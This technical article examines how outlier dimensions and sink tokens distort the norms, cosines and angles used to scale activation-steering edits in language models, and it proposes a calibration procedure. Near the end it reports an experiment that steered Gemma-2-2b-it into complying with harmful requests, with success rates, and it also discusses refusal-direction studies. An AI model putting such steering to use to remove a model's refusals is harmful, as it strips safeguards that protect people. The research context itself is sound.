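Published measurements mostly give each dimension's share of the variance, which is a different quantity from ρ.

| Model | Tokens and layer | Largest dimension's share of variance |
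|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Text of the request | 59% (dimension 458) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Text of the request | 32% (dimension 788) |
| OLMo-3-7B | Text of the request | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Decision token | At most 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Decision token | 0.2% |
| Eight models, 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | Tokens from 100 prompts, last layer | 9% on average (1% to 17%) |

The first five rows come from Reblitz-Richardson, who studied how models decide whether to refuse a request. The decision token is a formatting token at the end of the prompt. Reblitz-Richardson calls it clean in Llama-3.1 because the outlier that dominates elsewhere has little effect on measurements there.

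The last row comes from *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), which also found that the top five dimensions accounted for 19% of the variance on average, ranging from 4% to 31%. These figures describe the last layer, by which point many models have already cancelled their massive activations, so they provide little information about the middle layers, where most steering takes place.

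Variance measures how much a coordinate differs from its average, while the norm depends on its distance from zero. If dimension i has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² over tokens, its average squared value is

mean of hᵢ² = μᵢ² + σᵢ²

The squared norm includes μᵢ² as well as the variance, so a nearly constant outlier can make up most of the squared norm and almost none of the variance. Suppose the outlier in the earlier example averages 150 with a standard deviation of 3, while the other 4,095 coordinates average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The outlier then accounts for 9/4,104 of the total variance, or 0.2%, but 84.6% of the squared norm.

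Reblitz-Richardson measured the same variance share, 0.2%, at OLMo-3's decision token. We cannot tell from that share alone whether ρ there is close to zero or close to 0.85, and the same is true of Llama-3.1's clean decision token. A low variance share is reassuring for comparisons that subtract the mean, but a reference norm does not subtract it. Massive activations vary little between texts, and Qiu and colleagues describe residual sinks as independent of the input, so ρ could be much larger than the variance share in practice.

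A high variance share can also mislead. Suppose a dimension has the value 300 at one token in 100 and ordinary values at the rest. It would have 18% of the variance, even though ρ would be only about 0.02% at the other 99 tokens. Excluding the one unusual token would be enough to solve the problem.

Sink tokens could explain much of the variance in the middle layers. Chakraborty and colleagues pooled their prompts' tokens and found that in all eight models, the variance in these layers lay almost entirely along one direction. Li and Subramani, who recorded activations only at selected words, found a similar concentration in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, but not in Llama-3.1. Llama's tokenizer puts a marker before the text, so no selected word was the first token. The other three models' tokenizers add no marker by default, so some selected words probably came first. This contrast between models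 suggests that the dominant direction is mostly the difference between sink tokens and all the others, though neither group tested that explanation.

One outlying direction can also involve several dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson reports the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions share the variance and is 1 if all of it lies along a single direction. The ratio was 1.0 in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. At a ratio of 1.5, one direction must have at least two thirds of the variance, but dimension 788 of Llama-3.1-8B has only 32%. If both figures describe the same activations, other dimensions must vary with dimension 788, and leaving out only that dimension would miss more than half of the variance along the outlying direction.

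### Outliers in the steering vector

The vector that a researcher adds can also have outlier dimensions. Let ρ_v be the fraction of its squared length in those dimensions. After the vector is scaled to length 1, its component in the ordinary dimensions has length √(1 − ρ_v), which is 0.5 when ρ_v = 0.75.

With this correction, the edit's strength within the ordinary dimensions becomes

c · √(1 − ρ_v) / √(1 − ρ)

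If the vector and the stream have the same outlier share, the two errors cancel and the strength is exactly c. The shares can differ, however, because an outlier stays in a difference-in-means vector only if its average differs between the two sets of examples. A constant outlier cancels out of the vector but still inflates the norm of the stream.

Such a difference can arise by accident. Suppose someone averages LLaMA2-7B's activations over all tokens, and the texts that show the target behaviour are 100 tokens long while the others are 110. The first token then carries slightly more weight in the average for the shorter texts. If its two massive coordinates are 2,622 and 1,547, as assumed earlier, their averages differ by 2.4 and 1.4 between the two sets, which gives a combined length of 2.8. If the difference due to the behaviour itself has length 2, a tenth of an ordinary token's norm,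 ρ_v is 0.66, and the component of the unit vector in the ordinary dimensions has a length of only 0.59.

The part of the edit in the outlier dimensions also changes the number that RMSNorm divides by. In the example row with its coordinate of 150, adding a vector with ρ_v = 0.66 at c = 0.5 shrinks the row's original ordinary content by 29% after normalisation if the vector increases the outlier. Reversing the vector to suppress the behaviour makes the same content grow by 41%. A model could therefore respond differently to positive and negative steering for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

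A related problem arises when researchers compare a steering vector with random directions of the same length, as they often do. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has on average only 0.02% of its squared length in any one dimension, so nearly all of it goes to the ordinary dimensions. With ρ_v = 0.66, the steering vector would be only 59% as strong in those dimensions as the random control.

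This mismatch might have affected one of Reblitz-Richardson's tests. At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering with a harmfulness vector switched none of 100 replies between compliance and refusal, at half or all of the residual norm. For 20 random vectors of equal length, the 95th percentile of the share of replies switched was 61% at half the norm and 83% at the full norm. The harmfulness vector also shifted replies consistently towards the safe side, so its direction clearly mattered. Measuring its outlier share would show whether it was also weaker than the random vectors in the ordinary dimensions.

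Li and Subramani report that steering worked less well in the middle layers of models with strongly concentrated variance. They used unscaled differences with a fixed multiplier, so unit scaling cannot be the reason. They also judged success with a classifier on the activations rather than by the model's output. The only model they name as an exception to effective steering, DeBERTa-v3-Large, is among those whose variance became concentrated only gradually.

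### Misleading cosine similarities

Researchers often compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that a few "rogue dimensions" can dominate this measure in language models.

Suppose two vectors have the same outlier share ρ, with the same sign in the outlier dimension, and that their ordinary parts have cosine similarity s. The cosine similarity of the full vectors is then

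ρ + (1 − ρ)s

With ρ = 0.846, two vectors with unrelated ordinary parts have a similarity of 0.85. Even if their ordinary parts point in opposite directions, the similarity is 0.69. The formula applies to steering vectors too, with ρ_v in place of ρ.

In Qwen2.5-7B, Reblitz-Richardson found a similarity of 0.90 in magnitude between difference-in-means directions from two datasets, labelled ethics and moral. This is weak evidence that the directions for these related concepts are similar, although they might well be. Among random directions drawn to match the model's own pattern of variance, the 95th percentile of similarity was 0.995. That percentile was 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B and only 0.26 in OLMo-3.

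The usual remedy is to subtract each dimension's mean and divide by its standard deviation before comparing directions. Reblitz-Richardson calculated these standard deviations without sink tokens, and the participation ratio rose from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama.

Another remedy is to remove every dimension that accounts for more than 5% of the variance, but this can lead to the opposite conclusion from standardisation. Reblitz-Richardson used both to test whether a direction for refusal lay within a set of directions for moral judgement. After standardisation, the refusal direction's overlap with that set was 0.20, compared with 0.10 for the control directions. After the high-variance dimensions were removed, its overlap was 0.21, compared with 0.45 to 0.55 for the controls. Reblitz-Richardson treats such a disagreement as a reason to measure at a different token or with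 a different prompt format, because neither correction can be trusted.

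## Norms that leave out outlier tokens or dimensions

A reference norm can leave out outlier tokens, outlier dimensions or both. Leaving out dimensions can correct for sink tokens as well as residual sinks, because most of a sink token's norm comes from its outlier dimensions. However, this requires deciding which dimensions count as outliers, and a poor choice can leave the error in place.

### Leaving out tokens

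The simplest change is to drop the first token and average the norms of the rest. People who train sparse autoencoders already do this. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds activation vectors from a small number of learned features, and it trains badly if some input vectors have norms hundreds of times larger than others. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) drops the first position of every sequence, so 2,048 tokens yield 2,047 activations, and then computes a single scale from about a million of these activations.

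*Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, leaves out the beginning-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens. It then divides all activations at a given site by one number, chosen so that their mean squared norm is 1. Including the first token would have distorted this mean even more than a mean of unsquared norms.

Dropping one position is enough only if all the long rows are there. In the stylised LLaMA2-7B example, the first full stop has a norm of about 933 and ordinary tokens have a norm of 20. For a text of 100 tokens, the mean without the first token is

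(933 + 98 × 20) / 99 ≈ 29

which is still 46% too high.

Filtering by norm removes high-norm activations at any token position. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a filter that removes training activations whose norm, after subtracting the mean activation, exceeds ten times the median. In the stylised example, ten times the median norm is 200, and this cut-off removes both the first token and the full stop.

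The threshold also limits the error from large-norm tokens that fall below it. If a fraction p of tokens have norms just under m times the ordinary norm, they raise the mean by at most (m − 1)p. With m = 10 and one such token in 100, the limit is 9%. Among the first-token spikes that Gahtan and colleagues measured, Llama-3.1-8B's is far above a threshold of m = 10, but Gemma-3-12b's is only just above it.

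A sparse autoencoder trained on filtered data reconstructs the tokens the filter removed badly. In the same paper, the reconstruction error for GPT-2 was 9% of the variance on tokens below the cut-off, but 3.5 times the variance over all tokens. For Gemma-2-2B the figures were 17% and 6.4 times. Filtering does much less harm to a reference norm, which doesn't have to reconstruct anything. But the resulting norm reflects only the tokens that passed the filter, so it is a poor guide to the length of an edit at a sink token.

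Taking the median over tokens requires no threshold:

R = median of ‖h₁‖, ‖h₂‖, …, ‖h_N‖

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used this norm to study whether models can tell where someone has altered their activations. They gave OLMo 3 models nine short numbered sentences, added a vector at every token of one sentence and asked which sentence had changed. The vector's length was α times the median norm over the tokens of the nine sentences, so at α = 4 it was four times as long as a typical activation vector in those sentences. The prompt began with instructions, so the median did not include the first token, and a median would have limited the effect of that token's outlier norm anyway. They also measured the norm on the same kind of token that they edited.

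Even so, equal values of α did not have equal effects. With α = 4, the 32-billion-parameter model identified the sentence 89.6% of the time when the vector was injected at layer 0 and 37.7% of the time at layer 6, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Much of this difference could come from what the layers do rather than from the norm. Rubin and colleagues also warn that scaling by the norm does not guarantee comparable disruption across training checkpoints.

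The median ignores long rows as long as they are fewer than half of all rows, but it leaves a residual sink in place.

### Subtracting the mean first

Both of the 2026 papers on sparse autoencoders measure the norm after subtracting the mean activation μ:

‖h − μ‖

Centring removes a constant residual sink almost completely. The earlier outlier of 150 ± 3 would add only about 9 to the centred squared norm.

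Computing the mean μ before removing sink tokens can distort it. Suppose that one token in 100 has the two massive coordinates assumed for LLaMA2-7B, 2,622 and 1,547, and that all other tokens are close to zero in those dimensions. Then μ is about 26 and 15 in those dimensions, and subtracting it from an ordinary row of norm 20 increases the row's norm to about 36, a factor of 1.8.

Another drawback of centring for steering is that the model doesn't do it, since neither RMSNorm nor LayerNorm subtracts an average over tokens. If ordinary dimensions also have nonzero means, the next block receives those means and may use them, but the centred norm leaves them out.

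### Leaving out or limiting dimensions

The most direct way to exclude outlier dimensions is to choose a fixed set O from calibration text and compute

‖h‖₋O = √(sum of hᵢ² over the dimensions i not in O)

This fixed-mask norm equals ‖h‖√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the outlier share for the set O. It also works at sink tokens if O includes the dimensions of their massive activations. For LLaMA2-7B's first token, masking dimensions 1415 and 2533 reduces the estimated norm from 3,044 to 19. Under the own-token rule with c = 0.5, an edit at that token would then have length 9.5 instead of 1,522.

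A trimmed norm drops the k largest coordinates of each row, whichever dimensions they are in. It needs no calibration and adapts when outliers move to other dimensions.

Winsorising means limiting extreme values instead of removing them. For a norm, one can replace every magnitude above a cap T by T:

‖h‖_cap = √(sum of min(|hᵢ|, T)²)

The choice of T determines whether this works. Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether outliers explained their ranking of eight models by how widely activations spread over different directions. They centred the activations, then winsorised the five highest-variance dimensions at three standard deviations. The ranking did not change, but their outliers were fairly mild.

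Capping each dimension at three standard deviations from its mean would do little to limit outliers in a reference norm. An uncentred residual sink of 150 ± 3 stays close to its own mean, so the cap doesn't reduce it. A massive activation raises the standard deviation that sets its cap. If a dimension is 2,622 at one token in 100 and near zero elsewhere, its standard deviation is 261 and the cap is about 809, still thousands of times the ordinary level. A cap based on the median magnitude within the row avoids both problems. If set at ten times the median, it rarely affects a Gaussian coordinate, and a single capped coordinate adds only about 1% to the squared norm of a row with 4,096 dimensions.

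One can go further and estimate the norm from the median coordinate alone:

‖h‖_med = κ · √d · median(|h₁|, …, |h_d|)

For Gaussian coordinates with mean zero, κ is 1/0.6745, or 1.48. This estimate is robust to outliers as long as they make up less than half of the dimensions, but its accuracy depends on how the other coordinates are distributed. If they all had the same magnitude, κ should be 1, and using 1.48 would make the norm 48% too large. If they had heavier tails than a Gaussian, as LLaMA2-7B's do, using 1.48 would make the norm too small.

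### Weighting dimensions by use or by spread

Exclusion treats a dimension as either fully relevant or irrelevant. The gains of the next normalisation step give intermediate weights:

‖γ ⊙ h‖ = √(sum of γᵢ²hᵢ²)

Weighting each dimension by its gain is nearly the same as masking an outlier dimension if its gain is tiny, but the outlier still counts in full if its gain is similar to the others.

OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes a case that suits gain weighting. Bird-MAE is a transformer for birdsong with 1,024 dimensions. One dimension lay between 2,550 and 4,625 at all 300,000 tokens recorded, while the others mostly stayed within ±10. These ranges imply an outlier share of at least about 98%. Because the dimension is large at every token, filtering tokens or taking a median over them would not lower that share. The group reports that the LayerNorm gain on this dimension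 is near zero, but doesn't show the analysis. About 80% of the features in the group's sparse autoencoders were dead from the start of training, and recording activations after the normalisation fixed this.

Gain weighting requires choosing a set of gains, because the attention block and the feed-forward block after an edit each have their own. It also ignores the weight matrices that follow, which can amplify a dimension that has a small gain. It does not apply to OLMo 3, where blocks receive the stream without normalising it first.

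Standardising weights each dimension by how much it varies instead:

‖h‖_std = √(sum of ((hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²)

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of dimension i over calibration tokens. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) scales its inputs to zero mean and unit variance in this way before training sparse autoencoders, using statistics from 50,000 activations. After standardising, each dimension contributes an average of 1 to the squared norm, so the average squared norm is always d. The reference norm is therefore about √d at every layer, and differences in scale affect only the norm of the edit, ‖a·v/σ‖.

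Standardising treats dimensions separately, but outliers often rise and fall together. A covariance-based distance accounts for this by rescaling along the directions in which activations vary:

√(sum over j of (uⱼ · (h − μ))² / (λⱼ + ε))

where the uⱼ are directions at right angles to each other, λⱼ is the variance along each, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by almost zero. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same rescaling with ε set to one ten-thousandth of the largest variance.

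When an outlier supplies the largest variance, the constant ε is large compared with the variance of ordinary coordinates. In the example with one LLaMA2-7B sink token in 100, the largest variance is about 92,000, so ε is 9.2, while an ordinary coordinate has a variance of about 0.09. The formula would therefore divide all ordinary coordinates by nearly the same number, shrinking the outlying direction relative to the rest but barely changing the ordinary coordinates relative to each other. That may be enough for a reference norm, but it falls short of the full equalisation that the formula appears to provide.

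### One row under each norm

The row used earlier, with 4,095 coordinates of magnitude 1 and one of magnitude 150, shows the differences. The table's last column gives the length of an edit with c = 0.5 that lies entirely in ordinary dimensions. An edit half as long as the ordinary content would have length 32.

| Reference norm | Value | Edit at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full norm | 163.1 | 81.5 |
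| Median over tokens, if all rows are like this one | 163.1 | 81.5 |
| Fixed mask containing the outlier | 64.0 | 32.0 |
| Largest 10 coordinates dropped | 63.9 | 32.0 |
| Coordinates capped at 10 times the median | 64.8 | 32.4 |
| Median coordinate × √d | 64.0 | 32.0 |
| Median coordinate × √d × 1.48 | 94.9 | 47.4 |
| Gain-weighted, outlier gain 0.006 and others 1 | 64.0 | 32.0 |
| Gain-weighted, outlier gain 0.55 and others 1 | 104.4 | 52.2 |
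| Standardised, outlier 150 ± 3 and others 0 ± 1 | 64.0 | 32.0 |

Masking, trimming, capping and standardising give norms within about 1% of each other here because the row has one outlier, far from everything else. The choice between them hardly matters for such a row. The gain-weighted norm differs when the outlier's gain is 0.55, as it should, because the next block then uses part of the outlier.

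### A calibration procedure

The following steps combine these practices. The threshold of ten is a starting point, not an established standard.

1. Choose the layer and the positions to edit. Run calibration text in the same format as the real prompts, and record the stream at that layer and those positions only.
2. Find the outlier tokens. Compute each row's norm, set aside rows above ten times the median, and decide whether to edit such tokens at all.
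3. Find the outlier dimensions. For each dimension, take the median magnitude over the remaining tokens. Put the dimension in O if that is more than ten times the typical value across dimensions. If the edit will include sink tokens, add the dimensions that are extreme there, since a median over other tokens won't find them.
4. Compute the reference R₋O, the median of ‖h‖₋O over the remaining tokens.
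5. Measure the edit in the same norm. With v of length 1, set a = c₋O · R₋O / ‖v‖₋O, where c₋O is the intended strength in ordinary dimensions.
6. Report c₋O, the ordinary relative strength c = a/R with R the median full norm over the same tokens, the outlier share ρ of the stream and ρ_v of the steering vector, and the members of O.

Suppose that every row is like the one in the table and that 36% of the steering vector's squared length is in the outlier dimension. Then R₋O is 64 and ‖v‖₋O is √0.64, or 0.8. For a strength of 0.25 in the ordinary dimensions, the edit needs length

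a = 0.25 × 64 / 0.8 = 20

The edit's relative strength by the full norm is 20/163, or 0.12. Readers can't repeat the edit from "0.12" or "0.25" alone unless they know which norm was used. Reporting both numbers and the two shares lets them check the conversion.

Dividing by ‖v‖₋O is risky when the vector lies mostly in O. At ρ_v = 0.99 it makes the edit ten times longer, with nearly all of the added length in the outlier dimensions. A high ρ_v is a reason to find out where the vector's outliers come from before scaling it, because they may only be a result of unequal text lengths.

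The threshold in step 3 limits how much error each missed dimension can add. In a row of 4,096 dimensions with Gaussian ordinary coordinates, a missed dimension just below ten times the median adds about 1.1% to the ordinary squared norm. Twenty of them would add 22%, which raises the norm by about 10%. Repeating the calculation with thresholds of five and twenty times the median shows whether the result depends on the threshold.

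A model without outliers provides another check, because the full norm and the norm with exclusions should agree there. Reblitz-Richardson applied the same test to standardisation, requiring it to lead to the same conclusion as the raw activations in OLMo-3, which it did.

No published study appears to have compared steering with the same vectors scaled by the full norm and by a norm that leaves out outlier dimensions. Xenos and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Raj all measured steering strength against the full norm, though their figures could be roughly converted if someone measured how much the outlier dimensions contribute to it. The argument for leaving out these dimensions is therefore that the norm then measures what it is meant to measure, but it is unknown whether this makes steering more predictable.

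### Where these norms go wrong

A fixed mask fails when an outlier appears in a dimension it doesn't contain. If the value of 150 moved to an unmasked dimension, the masked norm would jump from 64 to 163 and the edit would be 2.5 times as long as intended. Masking too many dimensions does much less harm. In a 4,096-dimensional vector without outliers, masking 100 dimensions reduces the norm by only about 1.2%. When an experiment covers several layers, combining the masks from all of them is therefore safer than using one layer's mask everywhere. This matters most for hybrid models, whose large values rise and fall between layers.

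A trimmed norm doesn't have this problem, and it is only slightly smaller than the full norm when there are no outliers. Dropping the 10 largest of 4,096 Gaussian coordinates removes about 2.7% of the squared norm, which lowers the norm by about 1.3%. Dropping the largest 100 lowers it by about 9%.

Trimming drops different dimensions in different rows, so the edit should be measured over the dimensions that remain after trimming the row it is added to. Trimming the row and the steering vector separately doesn't work, because the trimmed norm of a sum can exceed the sum of the trimmed norms. For example, if trimming drops only the largest entry (k = 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a trimmed norm of zero, but their sum, (1, 1), has a trimmed norm of 1.

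The right k is also unclear when there is no clear gap between large coordinates and ordinary ones. Data in *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) show this for Gemma-2-2b-it, which has 2,304 dimensions. On high-school biology questions, with values averaged over tokens and layers, the magnitude was 115 for the largest dimension, 17 for the fifth largest, 11 for the tenth, 3 for the fiftieth and 1.9 for the hundredth. The average over all dimensions was 1.17.

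If a single row had coordinates of these sizes, its norm would be roughly 145. Dropping the largest coordinate would reduce this to about 85, dropping five to 65, dropping ten to 60 and dropping a hundred to 45. These figures interpolate between the published ranks. Removing the top dimension makes by far the biggest difference, but the list has no clear point where the outliers end. The measured size of the same edit would differ by a factor of nearly two between k = 1 and k = 100.

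Standardising avoids the choice of k, but it divides by σᵢ, so a dimension that barely varies can dominate the result. Suppose an edit of length 32 is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, which puts 0.5 in each. If every σᵢ is 1, its standardised length is 32. If one dimension has σᵢ = 0.01, the 0.5 in that dimension becomes 50, and the standardised length rises to 59. Requiring σᵢ to be at least a tenth of its median value brings the length back to 32.4. However, if the model has learned a large gain or large weights for that dimension, the edit may be disruptive there, and this lower limit would hide it.

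### When outlier dimensions carry information

The discussion so far treats outlier dimensions as a measurement problem. Roh, Cho and Kim argue that they are functional units that respond to particular subjects, and that editing them is an especially good way to steer a model. If they are right, a norm that excludes these dimensions might seem to omit the most important part of the residual stream.

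They first set one dimension at a time to zero at every layer, for each of 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Zeroing the most damaging dimension for each subject lowered accuracy by an average of 14.6 percentage points in Gemma-2-2b-it and 51.3 in Qwen-3-8B, which put Qwen below the 25% expected from guessing. High magnitude was a good predictor of importance, as the 100 largest dimensions included 89% of the ten most damaging ones.

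However, zeroing a dimension removes its constant part along with any information it carries, and the constant part alone can be essential, as it is in LLaMA2-7B. Roh and colleagues did not test setting dimensions to their mean instead. A comparison between subjects is more informative, and suggests that some large dimensions contain information about the subject in addition to serving as general biases. Removing a dimension ranked high for the subject being tested reduced performance by 5.2 points, compared with 1.9 points for a dimension of equal rank from another subject.

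The steering experiment used 100 questions per subject, 50 to build the steering vector and 50 to test it. The vector was the mean activation on questions the model answered correctly minus the mean on those it got wrong. Whole-vector steering added this vector multiplied by a coefficient. The alternative kept only the k dimensions with the largest magnitudes on that subject and set the rest to zero.

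| Gemma-2-2b-it on 57 subjects | Average gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Whole vector | 1.51 |
| Selected dimensions, k chosen per subject | 3.09 |
| Selected dimensions, k = 100 | 1.47 |
| Selected dimensions, k = 200 | 1.61 |
| Selected dimensions, k = 300 | 1.86 |
| Selected dimensions, k = 400 | 1.86 |
| Selected dimensions, k = 500 | 2.07 |

With k chosen per subject, selective steering did better than whole-vector steering in 34 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 18. But selective steering had 50 settings to try, ten coefficients for each of five values of k, while whole-vector steering had only ten coefficients. Roh and colleagues report the best score on the test questions themselves, so more settings mean more chances for a lucky result. With k fixed, both methods have ten settings, and the advantage of selective steering drops from 1.58 points to 0.56 at the best k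 and disappears at k = 100. One question out of 50 is worth 2 points, so even the larger advantage is less than one question per subject.

They also report that selective steering beat whole-vector steering on four other models from the OLMo, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, by between 1.0 and 1.9 points on average. Such consistent gains are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the extra settings could still have given selective steering an advantage.

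A second test steered Gemma-2-2b-it towards complying with harmful requests. The highest success rate was 92% (46 of 50 requests) with selected dimensions and 84% (42 of 50) with the whole vector. The same number of randomly selected dimensions never reached 60%. With k = 100, the selected dimensions peaked at 84%, the same as the whole vector, so here too their advantage depended on k.

Neither test isolates the effect of the outliers. Steering the whole vector also edits them, so the experiments measure the effect of leaving out small dimensions. The selected sets also consist mostly of dimensions of ordinary size. On the biology questions, the hundredth dimension was only 1.6 times the average size, and the five-hundredth was about average. Yet the gains on MMLU rose as k grew from 100 to 500. If the few extreme dimensions were responsible for the improvement, adding hundreds of ordinary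 ones should have made little difference.

Roh and colleagues also did not use a reference norm. They multiplied the unscaled vector by a coefficient, and setting part of the vector to zero made it shorter, so edits with equal coefficients had different lengths. Their result is relevant to choosing which dimensions to edit. Choosing which dimensions to include when calculating the edit's length is a separate decision, since the steering vector can still change dimensions that the norm leaves out.

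The two choices conflict only when an edit lies mostly inside the excluded set. If all of v is in O, then ‖v‖₋O is zero, and the procedure above would require an edit of infinite length. Such edits need a different measure, and Gemma's dimension 334, the largest in these experiments, suggests what it should be.

In a biology prompt about lipids, dimension 334 had a value of 2,044 at the beginning-of-text marker and 326 at the next token. Later in the prompt, it was 148 at "lipids", 147 at "biology", 121 at "the" and 116 at a question mark. Most of its value is therefore present whatever the word, and only a difference of about 30 might indicate the topic. An edit of 30 in this dimension would be small compared with its total value but as large as the difference between a topical word and a question mark. The dimension's standard deviation over ordinary tokens, excluding the first two, would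 be a much better measure of such an edit than the full norm or the norm of the other dimensions.

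## Setting the strength by angle or by measured effect

A researcher can also set an edit's strength without choosing a reference norm, by fixing the angle through which the edit turns a row, using the difference between two sets of examples as the unit, or adjusting the edit until the model's output has changed by a chosen amount. Outliers distort an angle as badly as they distort a norm. They distort the other two measures less, but those have other problems.

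### An edit as a turn

A row has a length and a direction, and one can split the direction into a part along the steering vector v and a part at right angles to it:

h = ‖h‖ · (cos θ · v + sin θ · w)

θ is the angle between the row and v, and w is a unit vector perpendicular to v. Adding a vector turns the row and usually lengthens it. Aparin and Gaintseva, who measured how much norms vary between tokens, split the row this way to separate the two effects.

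The first experiment used simple classifiers to test whether information about a concept lies in an activation vector's direction or its norm. For the sentiment of short film reviews in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a classifier was 92.5% accurate with the full vector, 92.4% with the vector scaled to length 1, and 53.4% with the norm alone. The pattern was similar across seven models and four datasets, so nearly all the information about the concept is in the direction.

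To turn a row until its angle with v is φ without changing its norm, one replaces θ with φ in the formula above. Addition can reach the same direction with an edit of length

a = ‖h‖ · sin(θ − φ) / sin φ

This doesn't change the w part of the row, so the row's norm changes by a factor of sin θ / sin φ. If a row starts at right angles to v, reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes an edit of 0.58 times the row's original norm and makes the row 15% longer. Reaching a cosine of 0.7 takes an edit of 0.98 times the original norm and makes the row 40% longer.

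The formula still includes the row's full norm. For a row at right angles to v, turning it by δ degrees corresponds to a relative strength of tan δ, so turning every row by the same angle is equivalent to the own-token rule.

### Whether to preserve the norm

Aparin and Gaintseva steered the seven models at 75% of their depth towards truthfulness, positive sentiment and non-toxic text. They rotated each row to a target cosine, then multiplied it by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. The table gives the average gain on the steered task, in percentage points, and the perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's.

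| Target cosine | Perplexity, norm preserved | Perplexity, norm × 1.2 | Task gain, norm preserved | Task gain, norm × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

Preserving the norm exactly is therefore not always the most stable choice. At a cosine of 0.7, the longest rows had the lowest perplexity in every run. But the improvement was large only where the edit had already ruined the text, which is unusable at either 83.5 or 151.8 times the normal perplexity. At 0.3, where the task gain was nearly as high as at 0.5, the norm made almost no difference.

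Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer row can hold more information besides the steered concept. This is hard to accept as stated, because normalisation gives the next block the same input whatever the row's length. The length matters only when that block adds its output, which changes a longer row by a smaller proportion. If a strongly turned row leads later blocks to produce unsuitable outputs, a longer row would dilute them.

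Additive edits with the same target cosine also did much less damage at high strengths than rotations did, which fits either explanation. A further comparison fits less well. When every token received an edit of the same length, restoring each row's original norm afterwards hardly changed the results. Turning every token by the same angle also preserved the norm, but it did far more damage at high strengths.

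Sink tokens could explain part of the difference. Their rows are very long, so an edit of fixed length barely turns them, whereas an edit of fixed angle turns them as far as any other row. Sink tokens can't explain all of it, because additive edits with a target cosine for each token also turn their rows a long way, and those edits did comparatively little damage.

### How outliers distort an angle

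Turning a row by δ towards a direction at right angles to it gives

h′ = cos δ · h + ‖h‖ · sin δ · v

If v has no component in the outlier dimensions, each outlier shrinks by a factor of cos δ. A 60° turn would therefore halve the largest coordinate at LLaMA2-7B's first token, from 2,622 to 1,311. Halving this coordinate is much milder than setting it to zero, which ruins the model. But the same turn adds a vector of length 2,636 to a row whose ordinary dimensions have a norm of about 19. Even a 1° turn adds a vector of length 53, nearly three times that norm.

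Residual sinks cause the same problem at ordinary tokens. Let δ₀ be the angle through which the row turns within the ordinary dimensions alone. Then

tan δ₀ = tan δ / √(1 − ρ)

In the earlier example row, with one coordinate of 150 and an outlier share of 0.846, turning the whole row by 30° turns the part in the ordinary dimensions by 56°.

Outliers in the steering vector can even reverse the edit. Suppose that 66% of the vector's squared length is in the same outlier dimension, with the same sign as the row's, and that the rest of the vector is orthogonal to the rest of the row. The cosine between the row and the vector is then √(0.846 × 0.66), or 0.75, before steering, so the method would have to subtract the vector to reach a target cosine of 0.7.

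As with norms, the remedy is to measure the angle over the ordinary dimensions, or after multiplying each dimension by the next block's gain. One could also rotate only the ordinary part of the row. That would keep both the full norm and the massive activations unchanged, and a 30° turn would be 30° in the ordinary dimensions. None of the six methods that Aparin and Gaintseva compared does this.

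### The contrast between examples as the unit

A difference-in-means vector has a length of its own before anyone rescales it, and that length can serve as the unit. With Δ for the unscaled difference, the edit is

h′ = h + α · Δ

so α = 1 adds exactly the average difference between the two sets of examples.

In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) used this unit on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. The model assessed photographs of buildings after earthquakes and tended not to call them unsafe. Zhou subtracted the mean activation on emotionally neutral scenes from the mean on frightening ones, at layers 22 to 24 of 28, and added half of this difference while the model assessed the buildings. The share of unsafe buildings that it flagged rose from 27.0% to 75.7%. Subtracting the same vector reduced the share to zero, and a random vector of equal length had no significant effect. The model called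 buildings unsafe more often but became worse at telling unsafe buildings from safe ones, as its d′, a standard measure of how well an observer separates two classes, fell from 1.52 to 1.03.

The differences had norms of 33 to 59, while the average norm of the residual stream at those layers was 244 to 391. Zhou rejects the residual norm as the unit because an edit of that length would be about seven times as large as any contrast in the data and produce degenerate text. This is a good reason not to use c = 1, but the residual norm can still serve as the unit, since c = 0.14 gives about the same edit as α = 1.

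The better argument for the contrast unit is that outliers in the stream or the vector, however large, don't change the edit to the ordinary dimensions. The difference is not rescaled, so each of those dimensions receives α times its observed difference.

However, Zhou's results suggest that one unit, the full observed difference, is too strong an edit. When the model classified the emotion in validation scenes, its balanced accuracy (the average over the four classes) fell from 61.1% without steering to 33.9% with one unit of fear, where guessing gives 25%. One reason may be that the difference was measured only at the last token of the prompt, whereas the edit was applied throughout the prompt and the answer.

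The unit also doesn't make concepts comparable. Fear was usable at half a unit in either direction and happiness at plus half a unit, but sadness was not usable at any strength tested. Every positive strength of sadness made the model label at least 98.6% of scenes as sad. The unit also depends on the examples. If more frightening scenes doubled the length of Δ, the same α would give an edit twice as long.

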